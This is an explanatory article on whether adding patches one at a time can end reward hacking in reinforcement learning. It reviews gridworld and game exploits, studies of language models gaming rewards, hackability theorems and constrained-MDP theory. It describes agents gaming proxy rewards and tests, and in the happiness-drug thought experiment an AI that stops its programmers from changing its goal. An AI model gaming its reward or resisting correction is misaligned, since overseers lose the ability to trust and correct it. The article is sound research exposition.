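# Can Adding Constraints One at a Time End Reward Exploitation?

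## Rewards, exploits and the practice of patching

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training then makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Engineers have used the method to train game players, robot controllers and, in recent years, the language models that write software and answer questions. Designers seldom have a formula for what they want, so they reward something they can measure, and agents often find ways to raise the measured score without serving the purpose behind it. Designers usually respond by forbidding the exploit and training the agent again. Researchers disagree about whether repeating this process eventually leaves no exploits to forbid.

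### A boat on a small track

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a game small enough to work through by hand, modelled on a fault researchers had found in the video game CoastRunners. *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) describes the layout as a five-by-five grid with a square track round a central wall. Four of the track's eight cells are plain corners, and the four between them are tiles with arrows pointing clockwise. The agent steers a boat one cell at a time for 100 steps. It loses 1 point at every step and earns 3 points each time it drives onto an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow. The designers want the boat to race round the track.

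In the vocabulary of the field, the boat's position is the state and each move is an action. A policy is a rule that gives, for every state, the probability of each action. A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of the states, the actions, the rule by which an action turns one state into the next, a starting state and the reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on how the agent got there. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, in which later rewards often count for less:

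G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

The value J(π) of a policy π is its average return, and reinforcement learning searches for a policy with a high J.

A full lap takes eight steps and crosses four arrows, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. A boat that repeatedly drives onto one arrow tile and backs off it earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps, which is also 4 points over eight steps. Both courses produce the same sequence of rewards (+2, −1, +2, −1, ...), so their returns are equal for any γ. Over 100 steps each boat earns 50 points, but only the racing boat makes progress around the course, completing twelve and a half laps.

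Leike and colleagues therefore keep a second score, hidden from the agent, equal to clockwise motion minus counter-clockwise motion. This score represents the true objective, which is what the designers want. The points the agent trains on are the proxy reward, a measurable substitute for that objective. Reward exploitation (also called reward hacking or specification gaming) means raising the proxy reward in a way that fails or harms the true objective, and a channel is one route to doing so. In the boat race, shuttling has four channels, one for each arrow tile.

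Outside toy problems, nobody can simply switch to the hidden score. Sometimes success is easy to recognise but too rare to learn from. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, gives the example of the dungeon game NetHack, where agents win so seldom that researchers train them on the game's running score instead. In other cases nobody can define the objective. For language models, the substitute is usually a model of human raters' preferences, the judgement of another AI model, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026).

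A tie between racing and shuttling is a mild fault. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define the serious one. A proxy is hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if that set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) while J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

The boat race meets this definition too. A clumsy boat that races but bumps into the wall once per lap earns 3 points every nine steps, or a third of a point per step. Shuttling earns half a point per step, so the boat that makes no progress gets a higher proxy reward than the one that races.

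But an incomplete proxy isn't always hackable. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that should clean three rooms of equal worth. Rewarding it for two of the rooms is not hackable by their definition, because no choice that gets more reward does less good. Rewarding it for the attic alone is hackable, because cleaning only the attic gets more reward than cleaning the other two rooms but does less good.

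Agents with far more general knowledge can also get stuck in a loop like the boat's. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave language models a text version of the race, with 50 steps and no statement of the goal. In one run, GPT-5-mini shuttled between two cells after step 36, although its written reasoning mentioned the oscillation, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking sailed laps. This is limited evidence of exploitation because the model that sailed laps also collected more proxy reward on average (24.07 against 9.43), so the shuttling was partly a failure to find a better strategy. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden reward widened, apparently because the models settled on the first strategy that earned reward.

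### The patching loop

A constraint is an explicit rule, separate from the reward, that forbids, limits or penalises some behaviour. A patch is a constraint that designers add to stop an exploit they have observed.

1. Train the agent on the proxy reward.
2. Look for exploits. People read records of the agent's behaviour, or a monitor (a program or model that inspects behaviour and flags suspected violations) sorts through them, or a separate attacking agent hunts for loopholes on purpose.
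3. Work out which channel the exploit used, and write a patch.
4. Test the patch in both directions: the exploit must now fail, and honest work must still succeed.
5. Train again and go back to step 2.

Step 4 is easy to neglect. A rule that forbade the boat every move would end the exploitation but also prevent it from racing, and milder versions of that mistake are common. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) covers tasks in which an agent repairs faulty software and earns reward if the repair passes a set of tests. The paper used language models to write additional tests to reject bogus repairs, but 61.9% of the new tests also rejected the known correct repair. Training on such a test would punish the behaviour the designers want.

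How much one round of patching achieves depends on how broadly the designer interprets the exploit. Suppose the boat shuttles on the top tile, and the designer forbids backing off that tile. The next policy can still shuttle on the right-hand tile for the same half point per step. This is displacement, the movement of exploitation from a constrained channel to an unconstrained one. Since the track has only four arrow tiles, three more patches would block shuttling on all of them.

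A designer who sees what the four channels have in common can finish in one turn by subtracting 3 points whenever the boat backs off any arrow tile. The arrow points then cancel unless the boat makes progress, and any course that earns more than another has also gone further round the track. Both designers succeed here because the track is tiny and they know all of it. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) studies richer simulated settings in which patches are written rules. Loopholes were still accumulating there after 100 rounds because many patches addressed the visible wording of an exploit but not its mechanism.

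### Four forms of patch

The 3-point deduction is a penalty in the reward. A penalty lowers the reward for an exploit, but the agent will still use the exploit if it scores higher than anything else the agent has found. With a penalty of p points per reversal, shuttling earns 1 − p points every two steps. Racing earns 1, so any penalty above zero makes racing the better policy. But for a boat that has not yet discovered racing, the alternative to shuttling is in effect pushing against a wall, which loses 2 points in the same time, so shuttling scores higher until p reaches 3.

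A budget on expected cost leaves the reward as it is. The designer attaches a cost c to the unwanted behaviour and admits only policies whose total cost stays, on average, within a limit d:

E[c₀ + c₁ + c₂ + …] ≤ d.

An MDP with one or more such budgets is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Each budget limits the average over runs, not the total in any single run. If the limit is an average of five reversals per run, a policy that races without reversing in nine runs out of ten and shuttles in the tenth, with fifty reversals, still satisfies the constraint.

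A hard block removes an action, or replaces it before it takes effect. The listed action will never happen, provided that the rule is triggered in every situation where it should apply. Dharna and colleagues report an example from nuclear fusion research. A trained controller kept the plasma stable using magnetic coils that put mechanical strain on the reactor, and the researchers removed those coils from its set of actions. When a block enforces a formal safety specification, which is a precise statement of what must never happen, the blocking component is called a shield.

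The remaining form is a monitor that withholds reward from behaviour it flags, so exploits it misses can still be rewarded. Wang and colleagues point out that once a detector's output feeds into training, the detector comes under the same optimisation pressure as the reward, and the agent can learn to score well by evading detection.

Designers often combine these forms. When simulated hide-and-seek players learned to win by running away across an endless plain, the researchers added walls and a penalty for distance, according to Dharna and colleagues. The same forms are also used outside patching. To keep an agent safe while it is still learning, Leike and colleagues list a shaping reward (an extra reward term that steers the agent away from bad states), a side constraint inside the optimiser, and a fail-safe policy that overrides the agent's actions. In that setting designers can name the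 danger beforehand, whereas they write a patch after a failure has revealed it.

Penalties and monitors change the agent's reward, while budgets and blocks shrink the feasible set, which is the set of policies that satisfy every constraint in force. Hackability is relative to a set of policies, so a proxy that is hackable over all policies may not be hackable over a smaller feasible set. To end exploitation with budgets and blocks, the designer has to remove policies until the proxy and the true objective no longer disagree on any remaining pair, without removing the good policies.

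### What it means to close off exploitation

People who say that patching has closed off exploitation may mean any of three things, and the evidence each one calls for is different.

The weakest claim is that no known exploit still works. Anyone can check it by replaying the recorded exploits against the patched system, and it is often true after one round of patching. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) reports an audit of benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI agents. One patch cut the success rate of the original exploits to nearly zero, but several benchmarks, including the software repair test SWE-bench Verified, remained highly vulnerable to new exploits.

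A stronger claim is that the current agent can find no remaining exploits, and the evidence for it is a search that finds none. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes applying this standard to the language model of the same name. The developers had an attacking agent search their training environments, where it found many exploits they had never observed in training, and they continued until it could find no more in any environment.

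The two claims can differ greatly. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) describes a similar loop for grading rubrics, the lists of criteria a model uses to mark written answers. After the first patch, the attacker found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases. But repeated rewriting reduced the average lead of an exploit over an honest answer from 0.43 to 0.01 on a normalised scale.

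The strongest claim is that no exploit exists. A search that finds nothing cannot establish this, because a better searcher may still find an exploit. Dharna and colleagues describe a NetHack agent that earned the reward for reaching a distant character by eating a mould and hallucinating that the character stood beside it. Earlier agents in the same environment had never found this trick, though it had always been available to them. A proof that the proxy is unhackable over the feasible set could establish the claim, but it requires a mathematical description of the environment and of the true objective. Both descriptions exist for the boat race, but neither exists for a language model working on somebody's software.

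Much of the disagreement about patching comes from mixing these claims. Dharna and colleagues write that retraining a model on each new exploit cannot reliably prevent it from exploiting weaknesses that nobody foresaw. The MiMo developers kept patching until their attacker found no more exploits. Both can be true, because the attacker's failure is evidence only about that attacker and others no stronger, while the warning concerns exploits that no one has looked for in the right place.

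### Where the disagreement lies

Four positions remain even when the claims are kept apart. The first is that patching never finishes, because any proxy a designer can write leaves out something that a strong enough optimiser will find. Wang and colleagues lean towards this view, calling the artefact-by-artefact approach a game of whack-a-mole and judging it unsustainable. Researchers in constrained and shielded reinforcement learning answer that designers can enforce a constraint with proof, so that at least the behaviours they have specified stay within bounds. A third position is that patching does finish when exploits share a structure, as the four shuttling channels do, because each patch then rules out many exploits and only finitely many patches are needed. The fourth is that the fault lies in the optimisation itself. On this view, an agent that maximises a flawed score will find the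 flaws, and the remedy is to limit how hard it optimises.

Theory alone does not settle the matter, since each position is right under its own assumptions. Experiments and training records bear on three disputed questions. The first is whether a patched exploit tends to reappear through another channel or the agent turns to the intended task. The second is whether designers can find and patch exploits as fast as stronger agents discover new ones. The third is whether designers can detect exploits, and the other two depend on it because designers cannot patch an exploit that nobody has noticed.

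## The case that patching never finishes

The view that patching cannot end owes most to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI who was among the first to work on controlling machines more capable than people. Its strongest form assumes that the designers notice every exploit, understand it and write a patch that stops it. Even then, the proxy reward that ranked the exploit first is still in use, and it now ranks first another behaviour that the patches leave open. If there are enough behaviours to choose from, that one may well be an exploit too. The developers of the Qwen language models have come to a similar opinion from practice, that no fixed reward lasts.

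### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* gives the argument its name. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles, and Yudkowsky wrote much of its material on AI.) Suppose an AI's criterion ranks plan X highest, but X is bad, so the designers add a penalty P that they think covers everything wrong with X. The new top-ranked plan may be X′, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger P, because plans that share the features that made X score well are the most likely to score almost as well.

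The article's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness, defined over states of the human brain. While the AI is weak it pursues the goal in ways everybody likes, such as organising files, telling jokes and helping people take out the garbage. Its programmers then improve it and add computing power, and the range of plans it can conceive grows to include giving people heroin. They catch this in time and subtract 100 points from any outcome in which the AI administers heroin. The story continues, with the AI growing a little more capable along the way:

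| The AI's next plan | The programmers' patch |
|---|---|
| Administer cocaine | Penalties for every drug on the list of prohibited drugs |
| Research a new happiness drug that is on no list | A penalty for forcibly administering any psychoactive drug |
| Build a separate machine that administers heroin | The same penalty for machines in general |
| Pay humans to administer heroin | A penalty for all involuntary use of happiness drugs, worded to spare psychiatric hospitals |
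| Run advertisements so that people take heroin voluntarily | A penalty for AIs that persuade humans to use drugs |
| Help people take out the garbage again | None needed |
| Alter human brains to produce extreme levels of their own opiates, then look after the twitching bodies | None possible, because the AI can now prevent changes to its goal |

These programmers are good at their job. Their patches all work, and they get broader. But all of the patches concern drugs, and the last plan doesn't use any drugs.

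In general terms, the AI maximises a score Uᵢ in round i and settles on a plan Xᵢ that its programmers dislike. They add a penalty Pᵢ, making the new score Uᵢ₊₁, and the AI settles on something acceptable. When its range of plans next expands, the best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ is some Xᵢ₊₁ that differs from Xᵢ by roughly the minimum needed to avoid Pᵢ. As in the quiet period of the garbage example, the AI's behaviour between rounds looks the same whether or not the problem is over. Good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a patch has worked, since it covers only the plans the AI can conceive at the time.

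Arbital lists three preconditions for the problem, and patching can end where one of them fails. The AI must be searching for whatever satisfies its criterion, so a search blocked at X can arrive at X′. The domain must be too rich for the designers to list all of X's relevant neighbours. And the designers must lack an exact criterion of value for the domain. Noughts and crosses fails the richness condition because a designer who forbids the centre square can inspect the other eight and confirm that none is equivalent to it. The boat race also fails it, which is why one general penalty was enough. Chess is rich, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so nobody has to keep patching its measure of a good position.

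A single broad patch, such as "make people happy, but not in any low-value way", would end the loop if the AI's concept of "low-value" covered everything people would count as such. But that concept would have to contain the true objective in full, and the designers are using a proxy because they could not write the true objective down. The article compares "low-value" to "poisonous", a short word that people use easily even though the set of molecules it picks out has an extremely complicated boundary. On this account, a handful of labelled examples will not convey the boundary. Stuart Armstrong disputes this in his proposal for learning from past patches.

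A critic in the discussion below the article accepts nearly all of this argument but takes it as a reason to abandon the design. The critic thinks a system that maximises a score while avoiding a list of bad solutions is so plainly doomed that sensible people won't build one. The reply in the article's defence is that the problem arises for anything that takes a maximum over a rich space, probably including systems meant to do whatever their overseers approve of. Developers have nonetheless built systems of roughly the kind the critic describes, including the language model MiMo-V2.6.

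### Eurisko and other historical cases

An early program called Eurisko publicly went through something like one turn of this loop. Its author, Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, used it to design fleets for Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on warships under more than a hundred pages of rules. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that most contestants at the 1981 national tournament brought about twenty agile, lightly armoured ships, each with one enormous gun. After some 10,000 simulated battles, Eurisko had settled on ninety-six ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In its first match it lost fifty ships but sank nineteen of its opponent's twenty, leaving it with forty-six ships to its opponent's one. It won the tournament easily.

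One of Eurisko's tricks used the rule that every fleet had to keep a share of its tonnage out of the fighting as fuel carriers. Its fleet used warships for this, so that damaged ships at the front could change places with fresh ones at the back. The tournament's directors then slowed this exchange and made other rule changes. Lenat reports in *Nature of Heuristics III* that the new rules nullified most of the unusual features of the 1981 fleet but opened up a different set of useful combinations, and a new Eurisko fleet won in 1982. It included a ship designed to sink itself when damaged so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. The directors told Lenat that they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko won again, and he stopped entering.

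This evidence is only suggestive. There was only one round of patching, and Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and the program 40. Eurisko also did exactly what Lenat wanted, so its fleets count as exploitation only by the standards of the directors, whose rules were the constraints. The timing is stronger evidence. According to Johnson, the directors announced the final rules only about a week before the 1982 tournament, which would have been too little time for Eurisko to find a winning fleet in the first year. By the second year it had accumulated general rules of thumb that carried over to the changed game, so the patch hindered it less than the same patch would have a year earlier.

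Eurisko also exploited a measure that Lenat had created himself. The program kept a worth score for each of its rules, and Lenat noticed one rule whose score kept rising. The rule only looked for the most valuable new concepts and listed itself as their creator.

Reinforcement learning has since produced cases closer to the patching loop, and Dharna and colleagues collect many of them. The original CoastRunners agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and hit other boats, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. The hide-and-seek experiment has the clearest sequence of patch and new exploit. After the researchers fenced in the hiders, who used to run away, both teams developed the kinds of strategies the researchers had hoped for, such as barricading rooms and using ramps to climb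 walls. Then the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents propel themselves without touching the ground. The hiders learned to get rid of ramps by forcing them through the boundary wall at a particular angle. The hiders' trick fits the argument best, because the same team, with the same goal, found a new exploit after the researchers blocked the old one.

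In the strategy game StarCraft II, agents that earned reward for damaging the enemy let enemy shields recharge so that they could shoot them down again. Other agents ran out of the area in which the training software controlled them, and the game's built-in AI took over and fought the battle. The collection doesn't make clear which exploit came first, so we can't tell whether patching one led to the other. Exploits can also use channels that designers are unlikely to consider. In a hardware experiment, researchers set an evolutionary algorithm to build an oscillator but withheld capacitors, the components that normally keep its rhythm steady. The circuit that scored best was a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers.

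The same collection includes exploits that a single patch seems to have ended. An agent playing Pokémon Red earned reward for seeing new screens, so it stood watching animated flowers and water. After its developer raised the threshold for what counted as new, it explored the rest of the map. A robot hand fooled its human judges by placing itself between objects and the camera so that it appeared to grasp them. This stopped working when the researchers added visual depth cues. People collect such stories because they are surprising, so the stories don't show how often a patch ends an exploit.

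### Nearly every proxy is hackable

A theorem by Skalse and colleagues covers every case of a certain kind at once. It uses three terms, each relative to a chosen set of policies:

- Two reward functions are *unhackable* if no pair of policies in the set is better by one reward and worse by the other.
- A reward function is *trivial* if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and *non-trivial* otherwise.
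- Two reward functions are *equivalent* if they put the policies in exactly the same order, ties included.

Theorem 1 applies to any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, then any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the full set are also equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if, for each policy in it, every sufficiently small change to that policy's action probabilities gives another policy in the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, so apart from trivial rewards, the only unhackable proxy on that set is one that ranks every pair of policies the same way as the true objective.

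The reason is geometrical. Let F(s, a) be the number of times a policy takes action a in state s, on average and with later visits counting for less. The value of the policy is

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a),

which is a weighted sum of these visit counts with the rewards as weights. Within an open set, the designer or the training process can nudge the counts in any direction the environment allows. Suppose that two of them, x and y, can vary independently, and that the proxy pays x while the true value is x + y. Raise x by a small amount and lower y by twice as much. The proxy goes up and the true value goes down. A nudge like this exists whenever the two rewards favour different directions, and if they favour the same direction they order all policies alike.

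The cleaning robot example from the same paper shows that allowing random behavior can be enough to make a safe proxy reward hackable. The three rooms are equally valuable, and rewarding the robot only for the attic and the bedroom is safe if it either always cleans a given room or never does. With random behavior allowed, one policy still always cleans the attic and nothing else, for a proxy reward of 1 and a true value of 1. Another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic nine times out of ten, for a proxy reward of 0.9 and a true value of 1.9. The first policy earns more proxy reward even though its true value is lower.

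The theorem still applies if we consider only sensible policies. Skalse and colleagues show that it holds for the set of policies within any fixed margin of the best and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, since both contain open sets.

A reward with a penalty added is still a reward, so the theorem applies to it. However many penalties the designers add, the result stays hackable until it ranks all policies in the same order as the true objective. Skalse and colleagues similarly conclude that if the true objective is everything people care about, a reward for a narrow task such as washing the dishes will always be hackable with respect to it.

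### Why budgets do not escape the theorem

Budgets on expected cost shrink the feasible set, so adding enough of them might seem to end reward exploitation. Skalse and colleagues do not discuss budgets, and neither does *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which extends their theorem to agents that plan with a faulty model of the world. The following argument is an inference from the two papers together.

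Suppose that some policy π₀ has an expected cost Cᵢ(π₀) strictly below the budget dᵢ for each i. Expected cost is a value with costs in place of rewards. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that such a value is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so it changes continuously with them. A small enough change to π₀ therefore keeps every expected cost strictly below its budget. If π₀ never takes certain actions, we can shift a tiny amount of probability onto them and still stay under every budget. All policies close enough to the resulting policy also stay under every budget, so they form an open set inside the feasible set, and Theorem 1 applies.

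If two rewards rank all policies in an open set the same way, they rank all policies everywhere the same way, because the same weights determine the rankings inside and outside the set. A proxy that is hackable over all policies therefore stays hackable over the feasible set, however many budgets the designers add, as long as at least one policy stays strictly below every budget. For example, if the boat may average up to five reversals per run, a policy that averages one is enough for the theorem to apply.

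A limit of exactly zero differs from a budget with slack. No policy can make fewer than zero reversals, so no policy can stay strictly below the limit, and the feasible set may contain no open set. In effect, the limit removes the forbidden action and leaves a smaller decision problem. If the action is removed everywhere and at least two others remain, the theorem applies again to the smaller problem. But the proxy and the true objective may agree on the smaller problem even though they disagreed on the original, so an outright ban can succeed where a budget with slack cannot.

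### Finite sets of policies

The outlook is better when the agent can choose only from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that a finite list always allows an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two policies on the list have different visit counts. That condition is slightly too weak. With two policies, a proxy can only rank them as the true reward does (equivalent), rank them the other way round (hackable) or tie them (trivial). The same thing happens whenever the visit counts of all the policies lie on a straight line, because one comparison then determines all the others.

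*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives the corrected result that for any environment, any finite set of policies whose visit counts are not collinear, and any reward function R₁, there is a non-trivial reward function R₂ such that R₁ and R₂ are unhackable but not equivalent. The proof gradually turns R₁ into its opposite. Every strict preference between policies must reverse along the way, and each must become a tie before it does. R₂ is the reward function at the first tie, so it treats as equal some policies that R₁ ranks differently, but it reverses none of R₁'s preferences. Because the visit counts are not collinear, the change can follow a path that never ties all the policies at once, which keeps R₂ non-trivial.

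This is of limited use to a designer, because the construction starts from the true reward, which the designer lacks, and the theorem guarantees only that a suitable proxy exists. The list may also be long. An environment with ten states and four actions has 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576, policies that never randomise.

Neither theorem covers infinite policy sets that contain no open set. Skalse and colleagues give one example of such a set that allows an interesting unhackable pair and another that does not. The policies a large language model can represent probably form a set of this kind. A model has billions of adjustable parameters, but the number of texts it might have to continue is vastly greater, so the policies it can represent are a thin slice of all conceivable ones. Theorem 1 does not strictly apply to such a slice, which weakens any attempt to apply it directly to current systems.

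### What an omission costs

Hackability concerns how policies are ranked and doesn't measure how much anyone loses. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) addresses the loss. In its model, L attributes describe everything about the world that a human cares about, and the human's utility U rises with each of them. Resources are limited, so a state s is possible only if C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so having more of one eventually means having less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The human gives a robot a proxy that depends on only J of the attributes, where J < L, and the robot keeps increasing the proxy until it reaches or approaches the highest possible value.

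If the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its floor. Suppose an omitted attribute finished above its floor. The robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy score, so the state would not be final. Competition for the same resources is enough to cause this, even if the robot has no particular interest in the omitted attribute.

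Leaving an omitted attribute at its floor may be tolerable if the floor is high or the gains elsewhere are large. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which it is not. For any utility level u, however low, optimising the proxy will eventually push utility to u or below if two conditions hold. The first is that the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. The second is that some omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Roughly, the first condition means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Diminishing returns to each attribute, with some technical assumptions, guarantee this. The theorem holds for every method of optimisation and every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it includes, so reweighting the same attributes does not help.

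Their example is a system that recommends online content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but the proxy includes only two of the four. Whichever two the designer picks, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started.

The same paper also studies a human who revises the proxy at regular intervals, which is close to a patching loop. Without further assumptions, the robot might greatly reduce an omitted attribute between two revisions for a tiny gain on the proxy, so the best the human can guarantee is no gain in utility, by switching the robot off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then assume an efficient robot, one that gives up an omitted attribute only in exchange for something the proxy counts, and a human who chooses the attributes that currently yield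 the most utility per unit of resource. If the robot moves slowly enough between revisions, utility is then guaranteed to rise until the J + 1 most valuable attributes are equally valuable at the margin. If the robot also leaves every unmentioned attribute untouched, and the human names the most and the least valuable attributes at each revision, the process converges on the best possible state.

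So revision can finish in this model, but only if the human knows the marginal value of every attribute, including the ones the proxy omits, and revises before much damage is done. Designers who patch usually learn that an attribute mattered because an exploit has already depleted it. The robot must also leave the human able to change the proxy, the assumption that failed at the end of the happiness story.

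### Displacement in a world of three goods

An example shows what happens when designers protect omitted attributes one at a time. Suppose there are three goods, A, B and C, each starting at 4 units. Their true value is √A + √B + √C, which is initially 6, while the proxy reward is the amount of A. The agent can use up to 4 units of B and C combined, gaining 1 unit of A for each unit of B or half a unit for each unit of C. None of these exchanges increases the true value.

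| Patch in force | Final amounts (A, B, C) | Proxy reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (8, 0, 4) | 8 | 4.83 |
| B may not fall | (6, 4, 0) | 6 | 4.45 |
| B and C may not fall | (4, 4, 4) | 4 | 6.00 |

Without a patch, the agent uses up B because B has the better exchange rate for A. The designers see that B is gone and protect it. The agent then uses up C, getting half as much A for it. The patch protects B as intended but makes matters worse, because the world still loses one whole good and now gets less A in return. A designer who watched only B and the proxy reward would see B intact and a lower, less suspicious score, and would probably count the patch as a success.

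A weaker patch would have done better. If the rule keeps B at 2 or above, the agent takes 2 units from B and 2 from C, and ends at (7, 2, 2) with a true value of 5.47. Because of the square roots, losing half of each of two goods lowers the true value less than losing all of one.

The displacement happens whatever the numbers are, but the damage depends on them. If C counted for half as much, making the true value √A + √B + ½√C, protecting B would raise that value from 3.83 to 4.45. The loop also ends here after two patches, because there are only two goods to protect and the designers can name both. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require their impact-limited robot to protect everything the proxy omits. They describe this as hard to do in practice, since the omitted attributes are presumably numerous and the designers don't know what they all are.

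### A wrong ranking need not end in harm

The usual reply to the theorems is that "hackable" is a very weak criticism, since a single misranked pair of policies is enough to justify it. The two policies may differ only slightly, and training may never come near either one. Skalse and colleagues themselves write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". For example, the randomising robot's proxy misranks two policies, but an agent that maximises the proxy will clean the attic and the bedroom every time, which is most of what its owner wanted.

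The definition also counts disagreements in both directions, whereas training pushes only towards higher proxy reward. A proxy is hackable if some behaviour with a low proxy reward would score very well by the true measure. A dishwashing robot's reward is hackable partly because the robot could solve climate change and leave the plates dirty, but it is not a practical concern that training fails to find this behaviour. In one set of experiments that Skalse and colleagues cite, researchers built deliberately imperfect proxies for nine settings, and optimising them led to reward hacking in five. That is a high rate, but no one could have predicted which five from a theorem about what is possible. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a graded definition for faulty world models, under which a reversal counts only if both sides of the disagreement exceed some margin ε. It also gives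 conditions under which no reversal that large can occur.

Defenders of the pessimistic view can answer that optimisation moves towards the policies the proxy ranks highest, rather than wandering among policies at random, and the model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell puts the damage at the top of that ranking. However, their result needs much stronger assumptions than Theorem 1, including that the robot reaches the top. An agent that stops early, or is restrained by regularisation (a penalty for straying from a trusted policy), may get the initial gains and avoid the collapse. Skalse and colleagues worry about a case where the agent learns, early in training, a simple behaviour with high true reward and a modest proxy score. Both measures rise together for a while, so the designers come to trust the proxy, and the true reward falls only when further training finds a behaviour with a higher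 proxy score.

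## Constraints on expected cost and what they guarantee

Constrained reinforcement learning looks for the highest proxy reward that keeps expected costs within set limits. Among other results, researchers have proved when this method reaches the best reward the limits allow and how far a single training step can exceed them. How much these proofs help against exploitation depends on what the limits permit.

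### The constrained problem

The standard theory comes from Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*. A CMDP may have several cost functions C₁, …, Cₘ, each with its own budget dᵢ. If Jᵢ(π) is the average discounted total of cost i under policy π, the problem is to

maximise J(π) subject to Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i.

In a finite environment with known transition probabilities, a computer can solve this exactly by choosing the discounted visit counts F(s, a) first and the policy afterwards. Total reward and total cost are both weighted sums of these counts. The counts must also be consistent, so that visits to each state match arrivals there:

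Σₐ F(s′, a) = μ(s′) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F(s, a),

where μ gives the starting probabilities, P gives the probability of moving from one state to the next, and the second sum runs over all s and a. Maximising a weighted sum under conditions like these is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably. The optimal policy then takes each action in proportion to its count in that state.

### A budget of one exploit in ten episodes

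Suppose an agent makes one choice per episode. Honest work has a proxy reward of 4 and a cost of 0, while an exploit has a proxy reward of 10 and a cost of 1. The constraint limits the average cost to 0.1. If the agent exploits in a fraction p of episodes, its average reward is 4 + 6p and its average cost is p. It therefore maximizes its reward within the constraint by exploiting in 10% of episodes, for an average reward of 4.6.

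The optimal policy uses the whole budget because the exploit still earns the highest proxy reward. If the exploit is worth 0 to the designers and honest work is worth 4, using the whole budget raises the proxy reward from 4 to 4.6 and lowers the true value from 4 to 3.6.

In larger problems nobody can write out the linear program, so researchers turn the budgets into penalties. Each constraint gets a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0, the price of one unit of cost. The Lagrangian combines everything into one score:

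L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λᵢ (Jᵢ(π) − dᵢ).

With the multipliers fixed, this is an ordinary reward with penalties plus a constant, and any reinforcement learning algorithm can try to maximise it. For the example it is

L = 4 + 6p − λ(p − 0.1) = 4 + 0.1λ + (6 − λ)p.

The best policy exploits in every episode if λ is below 6 and never exploits if λ is above 6. At exactly 6, every value of p gives the same score. So no fixed penalty singles out the policy that exploits in one episode out of ten.

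A designer who wants to eliminate the exploit doesn't need that policy, and any penalty above 6 is enough. But the critical value is the exploit's reward minus the reward of the agent's best alternative, and designers rarely know either in advance.

### Adjusting the multiplier

Instead of guessing λ, designers can adjust it during training. Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy achieves for a given λ. D(λ) is never lower than the best feasible reward, because the net penalty is zero or negative for any policy within its budgets. The lowest value of D is therefore an upper bound on that reward, and the difference between the two is the duality gap. In the example, D(λ) is 10 − 0.9λ up to λ = 6 and 4 + 0.1λ beyond it. Its lowest value, 4.6, equals the best feasible reward, so the gap is zero.

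*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that this holds generally if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy stays strictly under every budget (Slater's condition). The proof uses the fact that, for any two policies, some third policy has exactly the average of their visit counts, and so the average of their rewards and costs. Loosening a budget therefore brings steady or diminishing gains in the best achievable reward, which is enough to ensure that the duality gap is zero.

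In a finite environment, this same slack lets the theorem of Skalse and colleagues apply inside the feasible set. The condition that this proof of a zero gap relies on therefore also ensures that the budgets cannot make a hackable proxy unhackable.

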